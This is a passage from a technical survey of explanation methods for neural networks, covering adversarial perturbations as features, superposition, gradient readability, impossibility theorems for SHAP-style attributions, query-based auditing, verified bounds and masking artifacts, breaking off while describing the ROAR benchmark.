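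R² is also an odd measure for ABLE, because ABLE's surrogate learns only from class labels. Tripling a network's logits changes its probabilities but not its boundary, so ABLE could return the same surrogate for both versions of the network, and that surrogate could not match both sets of probabilities. It would be better to test whether the surrogate predicts the correct class for new points near the boundary.

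The advantage in stability is small, and GLIME slightly outperformed the version of ABLE that uses only outputs. One dataset has six features, so any two top-five lists share at least four features and stability cannot fall below 0.67.

### Patterns that people cannot see

If a perturbation looks like static, it may still contain a pattern that the network has good reason to use. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that many perturbations do. In their account, a feature is any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, they define two properties:

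- A feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, so that it tends to have the same sign as the label.
- It is robustly useful if the average stays at or above some positive number when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each input.

A useful, non-robust feature has the first property but not the second. Suppose that x1 equals the label in 90% of cases and its opposite in the rest, while x2 is always 0.01 times the label. After scaling, the average of y·f(x) is 0.8 for x1 and 1 for x2. An attacker who can change one feature by 0.02 can lower the average for x1 only to 0.78, but can flip the sign of x2 and lower its average to −1. Training for accuracy alone favours x2, because x2 always predicts the label correctly.

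To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built new training sets from CIFAR-10. For one of these sets, they picked a random target class for each photograph, added a small adversarial perturbation that made an ordinary network predict that class, and changed the photograph's label to match. A picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these apparently mislabelled pictures alone, and it classified ordinary test photographs well.

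The visible content of each picture was unrelated to its label, so the new network must have learned from the perturbations. What it learned also helped it classify unaltered photographs. This is strong evidence that the perturbations contained patterns that distinguish the classes, not just quirks of the first network or its training examples.

Another experiment removed the non-robust features. For each training photograph, Ilyas and colleagues altered an unrelated photograph until an adversarially trained network's last hidden layer responded to both in nearly the same way, then gave the altered picture the training photograph's label. A network trained on these pictures in the ordinary way was accurate and fairly robust. When they used an ordinary network instead of the adversarially trained one to make the pictures, the network trained on them was accurate but had almost no robustness.

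If a network relies on patterns that people cannot see, a method that makes its explanations look natural may hide some of those patterns. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that getting explanations that are both readable and faithful depends on how developers train the network.

Not every adversarial perturbation contains a useful feature. Ilyas and colleagues cite Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples from which a new network could not learn to classify real images. A perturbation that looks like static could therefore be a useful feature or a quirk of one network. The mislabelling experiment can show which is true of a large set of perturbations, but not of an individual one.

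### Interference between features

More recently, researchers have looked for the cause inside the network. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the layer's activation space, and there are too many directions for all of them to be perpendicular. Activating one feature therefore slightly activates others, an effect called interference.

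An attacker can combine many small amounts of interference. Suppose a layer represents 100 features in 20 dimensions, and a target feature's direction overlaps with each of the others by 0.2. Changing each of the other 99 features by only 0.05 raises the target's apparent strength by about 1, as if it were fully present. Ordinary inputs rarely do this, because they activate few features at once.

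Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this idea in a small network that compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstructs them. When they made the features rarer, the network packed in more of them and generally became more vulnerable to attack. Adversarial training reduced this superposition. Some robust networks were harder to attack than their superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features probably matters too.

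Nobody can yet adjust superposition directly in a full-sized network, so the evidence there is indirect. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which describe a layer's activity as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. In an 18-layer ImageNet network, these descriptions were more accurate after adversarial training, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition. They could not think of another explanation, but the activity of robust networks might instead vary along fewer dimensions, which would make it easier to describe even if the features overlapped just as much.

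They also found that strong attacks on the ordinary network activated 351 features on average in the last stage, compared with 126 for unaltered images. The interference account predicts this increase, but the finding doesn't show that the extra features caused the errors.

#### Attacks predicted from overlaps

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, predicted the attacks themselves. For a linear network with one hidden layer, they proved that the most effective perturbation for moving an input from class j to class k is proportional to

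Wᵀ(w_k − w_j)

W converts the input into hidden activity, and w_j and w_k are the directions from which the network reads the two class scores. Attacks found by gradient search matched this formula with an average cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the formula is the gradient of the difference between the two scores, so a gradient search should find roughly this direction whether or not the network has superposition.

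Their control experiment is more convincing. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network gave each class its own direction, perpendicular to the others. None of 1,000 attacks then changed the network's answer without changing the true class. When they added more classes without adding dimensions, the network became steadily easier to attack.

For a more realistic test, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output. An attack that changes the prediction from "truck" to "car" also shifts the scores of other classes, for example by raising "ship" and lowering "horse". They predicted these side effects from the overlaps between class directions. The correlation between the predicted and measured effects was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions, 0.59 with five and 0.16 with ten.

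Overlaps in the last layer predicted attacks best in the two-dimensional network, which was also the least typical, with an accuracy of only 58.7% compared with 89.3% for the ten-dimensional one. Attacks still succeeded against the ten-dimensional network, where these overlaps predicted little about them. Interference in earlier layers might explain those attacks, but there could be other causes. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but is not the only possible cause.

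#### Does robustness require less superposition?

If superposition were the main cause, adversarial training should reduce it everywhere. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that it does not. They counted the effective number of features in a layer as

F = e^H, where H = −Σ p_i·ln(p_i)

and p_i is feature i's share of the total activity in a sparse autoencoder. If four features have equal shares, F is 4, and a layer with two neurons has two features per neuron. In simple tasks with large networks, adversarial training increased the number of features while making the networks more robust. In harder tasks or smaller networks, it reduced the number. The pattern held for several kinds of network on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a dataset of clothing images.

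This contradicts the simple claim that more superposition means less robustness. It is weaker evidence against the idea that interference makes attacks possible, because F counts features without measuring how much they overlap. A network could represent more features and still arrange them so that they interfere less where it matters.

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tries to connect superposition with non-robust features. The experiment used the same kind of small network as Gorton and Lewis, with 30 large-valued features to represent robust features and 70 small-valued ones to represent non-robust features. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 small-valued features.

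The design made this result very likely. By the paper's formula, the attacks had a size of about 1 or more, while the small features never exceeded 0.2. An attacker could erase or imitate any of these features, so they were of little use to the network. The experiment shows that the two accounts are compatible, but not that ordinary image networks behave this way.

If an adversarial perturbation contains a useful pattern, it shows what the network treats as evidence for a class. If it instead works through interference, it mostly shows how the network stores its features, and the parts of the image that change may have nothing to do with the class.

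### Why robust networks have readable gradients

Gradients also become more readable after adversarial training. They tend to trace the object in a photograph, a property researchers call perceptual alignment. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, explain this property using the data manifold, the thin region of input space that contains realistic inputs. From any photograph, some directions of change follow the manifold to other realistic photographs, and the rest lead away from it.

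The gradient g has a part along the manifold and a part pointing away from it, g_off. Small random noise of standard deviation σ in every direction changes the score by an average squared amount of about σ²·‖g‖². If the noise only points away from the manifold, the amount is about σ²·‖g_off‖². The ratio of the second amount to the first, ‖g_off‖²/‖g‖², is the share of the gradient's squared length that points away from the manifold. A network is therefore insensitive to small unrealistic changes, relative to its overall sensitivity, exactly when its gradient lies mostly along the manifold. For example, if the gradient has length 3 along the manifold and 4 away from it, 64% of the sensitivity is to unrealistic changes.

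Readable gradients also have to ignore the background. Srinivas and colleagues consider images made of a signal, such as a bird, and a distractor whose appearance doesn't depend on the class, such as the sky. They prove that the best possible classifier has a gradient only on the signal, because the distractor gives no information about the class. The proof assumes that images can be divided this way, but if birds usually appear against the sky and fish in water, the background is part of the signal.

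Robustness training seems to move networks in this direction because a network can usually ignore unrealistic changes without losing accuracy, while it needs to respond to realistic ones to classify the training data. Srinivas and colleagues do not have a rigorous proof that training works this way.

Their measurements fit the explanation. They trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 with different amounts of several kinds of robustness training, and estimated the manifold with an autoencoder that compresses and reconstructs images. There were three stages:

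- With little robustness training, the networks were more sensitive to unrealistic changes than to realistic ones, and their gradients were hard to read.
- With a moderate amount, sensitivity to unrealistic changes fell while sensitivity to realistic ones stayed about the same. The networks were still accurate, and their gradients were the most readable.
- With too much, the networks also became insensitive to realistic changes. Accuracy dropped sharply, and the gradients became less readable.

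They measured readability by comparing each gradient with the direction in which an image-generating model would change the picture to make it more typical. That direction is only a proxy for what the best classifier would do. They also added the letter "A" as a distractor to pictures of digits. The ordinary network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much larger for the robust network.

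This account seems to conflict with that of Ilyas and colleagues, because a pattern that distinguishes real photographs must vary among them. The conflict may come partly from how the autoencoder estimates the manifold. In the example with x2 = 0.01·y, x2 predicts the label perfectly but barely varies. An autoencoder that keeps only the largest variations would discard x2, so a change to x2 would count as unrealistic.

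### Explaining the network in use

The clearest pictures in this work come from specially trained networks and explain those networks, not the ordinary ones they replace. In Woods and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, the ordinary network was right on 92.2% of test images and the most robust one on 68.4%, so on at least 23.8% of the images the ordinary network was right and the robust one was wrong. For those images, an explanation of the robust network's answer cannot explain the ordinary network's answer. Even when the two networks give the same answer, they may do so for different reasons, especially if robust training removes the patterns that people cannot see.

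One reply is to use the robust network itself to make the decisions, so that the explanations describe the system in use. The only remaining question is whether they justify the loss of accuracy. In that experiment, adversarial training alone lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points, but it did not produce the clearest pictures. A hospital might reasonably reject a network that misses more nodules, even if its explanations are better.

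Another option is to use methods that work on ordinary networks. The perceptual-ball method works on them, but it makes perturbations readable by avoiding some of the changes the network is most sensitive to. ABLE does too, and its explanations are readable because the inputs are named quantities such as income. Khadka and colleagues have not yet tested it on images, where a list of 150,528 coefficients would be no easier to read than static.

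Ordinary networks probably also respond to some of the visible features that robust networks use, because those features help predict the class. An investigator can test this by giving an ordinary network the picture that a robust network's explanation produced, such as the sandwich with a hole in it, and checking whether the network's score for "donut" rises. Even if the score rises, the ordinary network may have relied mainly on something else when it classified the original photograph, and then the perturbation that looks like static could be the more accurate explanation.

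## Whether local evidence supports claims about wider behaviour

An adversarial perturbation shows what one change does to one input. People usually want an explanation to tell them more than that, and they extend the evidence in three different ways:

- From one tested input to its neighbourhood: "The score rises with income here, so a slightly higher income would raise it too."
- From a neighbourhood to distant inputs: "Income helps this applicant, so it helps applicants in general."
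- From an average over distant inputs to a neighbourhood: "This applicant's income raises the score above the average applicant's, so a higher income would raise it further."

Smoothness allows evidence at one input to support claims about nearby inputs, and it also determines how far those claims extend. If a feature's slope is s and the gradient changes at a rate of at most M, the slope keeps its sign up to a distance of |s|/M. In the small model x1 + x1·x2, the slope for x2 at (1, 1) is 1 and M is 1, so the slope keeps its sign up to a distance of 1, where it first reaches zero. Smoothness alone cannot support claims about inputs further away, so an investigator has to test some of them.

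The inference from an average to the model's behaviour near an input is easier to overlook, because people use SHAP to explain individual predictions even though it compares the input with a whole population.

### Opposite models with the same SHAP value

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with models of a single feature x, explained at x = 0.1. The baseline is drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1. With only one feature, SHAP is the model's score at the input minus its average score over the baseline.

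Two simple models of this kind are

f(x) = max(x, −c) and g(x) = 0.2 − f(x), where c = 1 − √0.4 ≈ 0.37

Both f and g have a score of 0.1 at the input. Near the input, f has slope 1 and g has slope −1. The average of f over the baseline is (1 − c)²/4 = 0.1, so the average of g is also 0.1. SHAP is therefore zero for both models, although increasing x raises the score of f and lowers that of g.

A SHAP value can also change when the function stays the same near the input. For example, if f has slope k instead of 0 below −0.37, its SHAP value at 0.1 becomes k/10.

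| Model | Slope at 0.1 | Average score | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| f, flat below −0.37 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| g, the mirror image of f | −1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| f with slope 10 below −0.37 | 1 | −0.9 | 1 |
| f with slope −10 below −0.37 | 1 | 1.1 | −1 |

These models are simple, each consisting of two straight lines, and the problem remains if the corner is rounded off. The function x + 0.29·(x − 0.1)² also has slope 1 and a SHAP value of zero at the input, and it rises over the whole range. Its gradient changes at a rate of only 0.58. For a slope of 1 and this baseline, the Taylor bound guarantees a positive SHAP value only if M is below 0.58. A network that is smooth enough for its gradient to be useful can therefore still be too curved for SHAP to reveal the direction of the slope.

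Every SHAP value in the table is correct as a comparison with the average, but it is a mistake to use these values to predict the effect of a small change.

LIME can have a similar problem if its samples are spread widely. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018) tested LIME on points that form two interlocking crescents and found that its surrogates fitted the model significantly worse close to the explained point than over a larger area. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) also reports much lower agreement near the explained input than across the full neighbourhood, and recommends measuring both.

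### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues extended the example to all attribution methods with two properties:

- Completeness: the attributions add up to the model's score minus its average score over the baseline.
- Linearity: if the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

SHAP and, under mild conditions, integrated gradients have both properties. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME do not.

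The theorem assumes that the baseline includes some values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to contain, for any behaviour the user wants to test for inside the neighbourhood, models that behave that way there and continue outside it as piecewise linear functions. Moderately large ReLU networks meet this second requirement.

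The user has two hypotheses about the model, such as "the score rises with this feature near the input" and "the score falls". The user sees the attribution and applies any decision rule to it, including a random one. Specificity is the probability of correctly keeping the first hypothesis, for the model on which the rule does worst. Sensitivity is the corresponding probability of correctly choosing the second. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

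specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin and ignoring the attribution gives a total of exactly 1, so no rule is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

The proof has three steps:

1. Take a rising model and a falling model, and adjust each one outside the neighbourhood until both receive an attribution of zero. With several features, build each model as a sum of one-feature functions, so that linearity allows each feature to be adjusted separately.
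2. Let h be the probability that the user's rule answers "falling" when the attribution is zero. The rule is then right about the falling model with probability h and about the rising model with probability 1 − h.
3. These probabilities add up to 1. Sensitivity and specificity are worst cases over all models, so they cannot exceed them.

The proof uses only models without feature interactions. For such models, occlusion gives the same attributions as SHAP if it replaces a feature with random baseline values and averages the results. The same examples therefore show that this version of occlusion also fails, even though it isn't complete when features interact.

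Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that interpreted Shapley values near zero as meaning that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival. Their theorem does not strictly cover this case, because it requires features with more than a few possible values and a criterion has only two, applied or not. The conclusion is still unsafe. Suppose a score is 1 when exactly one of two criteria applies and 0 otherwise. If both apply, each has a Shapley value of zero, but removing either one changes the score from 0 to 1.

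#### Average cases

A rule that fails for one pair of models could still work for most models, so Bilodeau and colleagues considered the models a·xⁿ − x at x = 1, where n is at least 2 and a is drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution. They state that the attribution has the wrong sign for at least a quarter of these models when the baseline's average of xⁿ is between 0.5 and 1.

The proof leaves out the baseline's average. The result still holds when that average is zero or negative, but it can fail when it is positive. With n = 2 and a baseline fixed at 0.8, the sign is wrong for only about 2% of models. How often SHAP is misleading therefore depends heavily on the baseline, even for a very simple class of models.

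### Experiments on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested small networks on eight datasets. Five were tabular (wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location and the age of abalone) and three were image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). They trained ten networks on each dataset from different random seeds and explained 20 test examples for each network.

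The experiments used two tasks. The recourse task was to decide whether increasing or decreasing a feature would raise the output more on average. The spurious-feature task was to decide whether the output was unusually sensitive to a feature. The correct answers came from varying each feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction and running the network on 20 altered copies of the input. The image experiments treated single pixels as features and tested ten of them.

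| Method | Tabular data | Images |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP and integrated gradients | Close to guessing in almost all cases | Close to guessing |
| Gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME | Sometimes much better than guessing | Close to guessing |

The version of LIME in these tests used Gaussian noise, like C-LIME, which suits questions about small changes.

These results agree with the theorem, but the recourse task would have been difficult for SHAP even if the networks had been linear. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP value has the opposite sign to its weight whenever the feature's value is below its average. The experiment used the attributions without correcting for this. The same effect may explain why integrated gradients generally did better when the baseline was each feature's minimum rather than its average, since a value is never below the minimum.

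The theorem covers every possible rule for interpreting the attribution. The experiments are weaker evidence that complexity made SHAP fail on these networks. The image results are also hard to interpret, because the approximation of SHAP masked groups of pixels while the tasks concerned single pixels.

### What the theorem leaves standing

The theorem doesn't apply to the gradient, which depends only on the model's behaviour right at the input. Bilodeau and colleagues state that one can always tell from the gradient whether a model is sensitive to a feature if the neighbourhood is small enough. Their proof shows that such a neighbourhood exists for each model, but not that one size works for every differentiable model.

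The gradient at a point supports claims about the score nearby if there is a limit, M, on how fast the gradient changes. Suppose a user wants to distinguish a score that changes by at most εδ/2 within a distance δ from one that changes by more than εδ. By the Taylor bound, the gradient is enough to do this whenever δ is at most ε/(2M). With ε = 0.1, this allows distances up to 0.05 for the small model, where M is 1, but only up to 0.000005 for the rippled function x + 0.01·sin(1000x), where M is 10,000.

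In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) extend the negative results to more kinds of explanation. They start with all the models a user considers possible and remove those that disagree with the observed prediction. They call an explanation informative if it then rules out some pattern of outputs on a random sample of inputs. This is a weak requirement, since an explanation meets it even if it only restricts the model in a tiny region.

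| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Differentiable functions, even with limited slope | Functions whose slope and change of gradient are both limited |
| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | Decision trees of limited depth |
| Anchor, a rule within which the decision usually stays the same | Trees of any depth, if the rule has exceptions | Trees of limited depth, or any tree if the rule has no exceptions |
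| Counterfactual | Differentiable functions, if it is just some input with a different decision | Differentiable functions, if it is the nearest such input |

The negative results hold because a rich class of models can fit any finite sample and still satisfy the explanation by changing outputs in a very small region. An anchor without exceptions avoids this problem because it fixes the decision for a whole region. The nearest counterfactual also does this, because every closer input must receive the original decision, but practical searches do not prove that they have found the nearest one.

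An explanation can pass this test and still be unsuitable for a particular question. For example, SHAP can be informative for a restricted class without revealing whether a score is rising, as with the earlier smooth function whose SHAP value was zero.

Some researchers have responded to the theorem by designing attribution methods it doesn't cover. *Prospector Heads* (2024), for example, presents one that gives up completeness and linearity. Such a method avoids one reason for failure, but it still needs its own evidence of reliability.

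The main objection to all these theorems is that they cover every model in a class, while training may produce only some of them. Hanin and Rolnick, for example, found that ordinary training did not produce the extreme sawtooth functions that networks can represent. This objection is a stronger defence of the gradient than of SHAP, because a network has to bend sharply near the input to make the gradient misleading about a small change, while a gentle bend far away is enough to make SHAP misleading.

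### Asking the network directly

An investigator with access to the network can test a claim without using an attribution. The effort required depends mostly on whether the claim is about the average case or the worst case.

The recourse question is whether raising or lowering a feature gives the higher average score. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and the two averages differ by at least 0.1, then 300 random changes in each direction are enough to identify the better direction with 95% confidence. This requires no smoothness, and the investigator can choose changes of any size.

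Checking that no change within a range raises the score is much harder, because a few queries can miss a narrow peak. Bilodeau and colleagues address this with a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the score can change. If the score rises by ε at some point, it must stay above its starting value within a distance of ε/L of that point, so random queries eventually land in that region. In their example, ten features can each increase by up to 0.05, L is 1, and distance is the largest change to any feature. They estimate that about 20,000 random queries would detect a rise of 0.01 with over 90% probability.

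That estimate is too optimistic because it assumes that the whole region around the peak lies within the permitted range. If the peak is in a corner, only 1/1,024 of the region lies within the range, and the number of queries rises to about 22 million. A regular grid needs fewer queries. With three evenly spaced values per feature, every point in the range is within 0.0084 of a grid point, so 3^10 = 59,049 queries are certain to detect the rise.

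With 20 features, the grid would need about 3.5 billion queries. The number of queries also depends on L. If L is 10 instead of 1, the grid for ten features needs more than 10^14 queries. The investigator must also know a valid upper limit on L, which the largest slope found by sampling does not provide.

Explanations may still help auditors decide what to query. *XAudit* (2022) reports that access to explanations significantly reduced the average number of queries needed to audit a model in its experiments, although the worst-case guarantees remained pessimistic.

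An investigator can support a claim about distant inputs by repeating the same test on a random sample of them. If deleting the word "plot" lowers the score in all of 300 randomly chosen film reviews that contain it, the investigator can be 95% confident that it does so in at least 99% of such reviews. This argument does not assume that the network is smooth. The result applies only to deleting "plot" from reviews from the same source, so it would not support a claim about restaurant reviews.

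### Pooling local explanations

Another approach is to collect many local explanations and look for a pattern. Günther and colleagues prove that, for the rich classes in the table, any finite set of uninformative explanations is also uninformative. For anchors, the result requires that their regions do not overlap. This is compatible with the argument from random sampling, because a random sample supports a statement about most inputs, while Günther and colleagues ask what the explanations rule out with certainty. They leave high-probability arguments of this kind for future work.

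The size of the change tested also matters. If the gradient is positive at 300 random inputs, it is probably positive at nearly all inputs, but the score could still fall after any change larger than a ripple in the model's output. An investigator should therefore test a claim about a £1,000 raise by sampling raises of that size.

Many scientists average the absolute SHAP values of each feature and discard the features with low averages. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, show that this can fail even when the average is zero. In their example, the data form a ring, and one feature has a SHAP value of zero at every real data point although the function clearly depends on it. This is possible because SHAP also runs the model on combinations of values outside the ring, where the model's output can cancel the feature's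 effect.

Their remedy is to shuffle each column of the data independently and compute the SHAP values on the shuffled table. Suppose the model has d features and scores between 0 and 1, and a feature's average absolute SHAP value is at most ε. Then some function that ignores the feature approximates the model with an average squared error below d²ε. The result also holds for KernelSHAP, with an added sampling error, even if KernelSHAP approximates the true Shapley values poorly.

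The guarantee is weak unless ε is very small. A constant guess of 0.5 has an average squared error of at most 0.25, so with ten features the bound improves on this only if ε is below 0.0025. The error is also averaged over the shuffled data, so it could be much larger on real inputs if they make up only a small part of that data.

Pooled explanations can also be checked against inputs not used to make them. *ExplainReduce* (2025) selects a few local surrogates to represent hundreds. On most of its datasets, about five were enough to match or exceed the fidelity of the full collection, and the best combination of methods also had low error on test data. This is good evidence that the selected surrogates describe the model on similar inputs. Average test error can still hide poor fits in small groups, and it does not show how the model responds to deliberate changes.

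*A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability* (2020) proposes a related check, a "mirrored" measure of fidelity that takes the input to be predicted and tests surrogates fitted around nearby points on that input. The usual measure instead tests a single surrogate on artificial inputs around the input it explains. The mirrored measure suits users who want to know how the model works on its actual task.

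Outside auditors who cannot query the model need far more data. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give a procedure that splits the observed cases into two groups and uses one to check the explanations given for the other. Suppose each explanation covers at least 1% of the population, and the auditor wants to know how many explanations are wrong for more than 10% of the cases they cover, with a 10% margin on that threshold. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on the number of cases needed is about a million.

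### Bounding every change at once

Verified perturbation analysis avoids sampling by calculating limits on the output for a whole set of changes. The simplest version replaces each number in the network with an interval and carries the intervals through the arithmetic. If both features in the small model vary by up to 0.1 around (1, 1), x1·x2 lies between 0.81 and 1.21, and the score lies between 1.71 and 2.31. If the decision changes only when the score falls to 1, no change in this set can alter the decision.

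Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis*, turn such limits into attributions with a method called EVA. For a set of changes B, they define the adversarial overlap as the largest amount by which another class's score can exceed the original class's score. Verification gives an upper limit A(B) on this overlap:

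A(B) = highest possible score of any other class − lowest possible score of the original class

If A(B) is below zero, no change in B can alter the decision. The importance of a group of features u is

EVA(u) = A(B) − A(B with u held fixed)

In the small model, the other class has a fixed score of 1, so A(B) = 1 − 1.71 = −0.71. Holding x1 fixed raises the lowest score from 1.71 to 1.9 and gives A = −0.9, so the importance of x1 is 0.19. Holding x2 fixed raises the lowest score to 1.8, so the importance of x2 is 0.09.

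The intervals are exact in this example but usually too wide in a network. For instance, when x lies between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic puts x − x between −1 and 1, although the answer is always 0. A certificate that no change alters the decision remains valid when the intervals are too wide, but the attributions can be distorted. Each attribution is the difference between two upper limits, and part of that difference may arise because the limits are too high.

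Experiments by Fel and colleagues suggest that tighter limits make attributions more faithful. On MNIST, the correlation between attributions and the effects of removing groups of pixels was 0.22 with simple intervals and 0.43 with a combination of methods that gave much tighter limits, where 1 is a perfect correlation. On CIFAR-10, a version of EVA that used random samples instead of verification had a slightly higher correlation than EVA itself, 0.40 against 0.35, but took about 15 times as long.

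Verification was fast on these small networks. One graphics processor produced 500 explanations in 1.3 seconds for MNIST and 12.7 seconds for CIFAR-10. But the CIFAR-10 network had only three convolutional layers and was 75% accurate. The changes were large, up to 0.5 for every pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is enough to turn any picture uniform grey, so the results describe much more than the network's response to slight changes.

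For a 16-layer ImageNet network, Fel and colleagues used a hybrid method that sampled random changes to estimate the range of activity in a late layer and verified only the layers after it. This took about a minute per explanation and lost the guarantee, because random samples can miss the most extreme activity.

Even a complete certificate covers only the changes around one input. To support a wider claim, an investigator could verify a random sample of inputs. If all 300 inputs in a sample pass, the investigator can have 95% confidence that at least 99% of inputs from the same population would pass for every change in the set. For networks too large to verify, testing many changes on many inputs can still show how often a pattern holds, but it cannot exclude rare exceptions.

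## Responses to inputs unlike the training data

Querying a network reliably shows how it responds to the inputs tested, but many perturbation methods test inputs that the network would never receive in use. For example, a network might assign "dog" a probability of 0.9 for a photograph, but only 0.4 when a grey square covers the dog's face. The network may have relied on the face, but it may also react to grey squares anywhere in a photograph, because its training photographs contained none.

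Suppose that covering a dog's face with a square lowers a network's probability for "dog" from 0.9 to 0.4. One control is to put the same square on the grass beside the dog. If this lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.7, the square can have an effect without covering any of the dog, and the missing face probably accounts for less than the full fall of 0.5. We can't tell exactly how much less from this control, because a square with sharp edges may disturb the network more on a head than on grass.

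### Two views of the same response

On one view, a network is a function, and its response to a grey square is as much a part of that function as its response to a dog, so the fall from 0.9 to 0.4 is a fact about the network and needs no correction. On the other view, training shaped the network's responses only to realistic inputs, so its responses to anything else are a by-product and do not bear on how it classifies real photographs.

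The two views disagree about the earlier example of the models x1, x2 and (x1 + x2)/2, whose attributions differ even though x1 and x2 are always equal in real data. On the first view, the explanations should differ because the models work differently. On the second, the models make the same decision about every real input, and their attributions differ only because of inputs that never occur.

Whether an explanation should cover inputs unlike the training data depends on the question. If x1 and x2 are readings from two sensors, an engineer who wants to know what happens when one sensor fails needs to know how the model responds to such inputs. An auditor studying last year's loan refusals has less use for the model's responses to applicants who could not exist. A model can also behave differently on artificial and real inputs, so a claim about its real decisions needs some evidence from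 realistic inputs.

### How much masking distorts the output

Missingness bias is the systematic distortion of a model's output when an investigator replaces features with values meant to represent their absence. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) reports that blacking out pixels skewed image classifiers towards unrelated classes and made it harder for them to use the parts still visible. LIME explanations based on these outputs were inconsistent and indistinguishable from random ones.

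The skew sometimes has an obvious cause. In *POMELO*, Ademi, Noppel and Wressnegger (2026) trained a network to recognise hair colour in portraits of celebrities, and black patches biased it towards "black hair". The cause is less clear in other cases. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) give the example of a network that found a tumour in a complete brain scan but changed its answer to "healthy" when black patches covered irrelevant areas and left the tumour visible.

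Ademi and colleagues also measured how unusual altered portraits were, using the activity in a late layer of a network trained on the same kind of portrait. Real portraits scored 413 on average, and portraits with black patches scored 717. Pictures from CIFAR-10, which contains no portraits, scored 640, so by this measure the patched portraits were more unusual than pictures of trucks and frogs.

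Rahnama and Boström (2019), in *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework*, compared LIME's altered texts with the most similar training texts, using a statistical test of whether two samples come from the same distribution. With 20 samples, the test detected a difference for all 717 newsgroup posts, and the classifier's outputs also differed for 515 of them. For photographs, they compared LIME's samples with other images of the predicted class and found a difference in all 188 cases.

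These results are weaker evidence that LIME's samples are unnatural than they seem. LIME's samples are all versions of one text or photograph, while the comparison samples are different texts or photographs, so even two hundred realistic pictures of the same dog would probably fail the test.

#### Separating lost information from distortion

Brocki and Chung (2022), in *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks*, tried to measure the distortion separately. They blurred parts of ImageNet photographs and recorded how much accuracy a ResNet-50 lost. Let F be the loss when they blurred the most important pixels first, and U the loss when they blurred the least important first. Part of F comes from lost information and part, F_A, from distortion. They estimate that

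F_A ≤ U + (F′ − U′)

where F′ and U′ are the same losses when each photograph's mask comes from the ranking for another, randomly chosen photograph.

The reasoning is that U includes the distortion from blurring the least important pixels, so that distortion can't exceed U. Blurring the most important pixels may create a different amount of distortion, because those pixels form different shapes. The borrowed masks are used to measure this difference. They don't indicate which pixels matter in the new photograph, so blurring in either order should remove about the same amount of useful information, leaving only the difference in distortion.

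For the first 20% of pixels blurred, distortion accounted for at most 3% to 11% of the loss with four gradient-based methods, and at most 38% with a random ranking. Brocki and Chung conclude that the test can rank methods meaningfully. Their estimate assumes that a mask from another photograph causes as much distortion, on average, as the photograph's own mask. That may be false if a blur that follows the outline of a dog disturbs the network more than the same blur elsewhere. The result also covers only blurring, which is much gentler than black patches.

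*DECAF* (Lei You, 2026) looks for responses that depend on the masking. The method takes two images that differ in one respect, such as the background, reveals both step by step from the same blank state, and compares their scores at each step. Suppose the half-revealed images score 0.7 and 0.3, but the complete ones score 0.90 and 0.89. The gap shrinks from 0.4 to 0.01, and the paper calls such responses fragility. It counts responses as evidence when they agree with a substantial final difference.

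In tests on photographs with altered backgrounds, changing only the way the images were revealed increased the total response by nearly 80%. The evidence barely changed, while fragility grew more than fourfold. An investigator who looked only at the total would have seen a much larger effect of the background, even though almost none of the increase was present in the complete photographs. The method does not identify the cause of fragility, which could be unfamiliar inputs, uncertainty near the decision boundary or badly scaled confidence.

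### Removing features and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed an influential solution called RemOve And Retrain, or ROAR. It tests attribution methods in four steps:

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image by importance.
2. Replace the highest-ranked share of pixels, from 10% to 90%, with the average colour.
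3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. A larger fall counts in favour of the attribution method.

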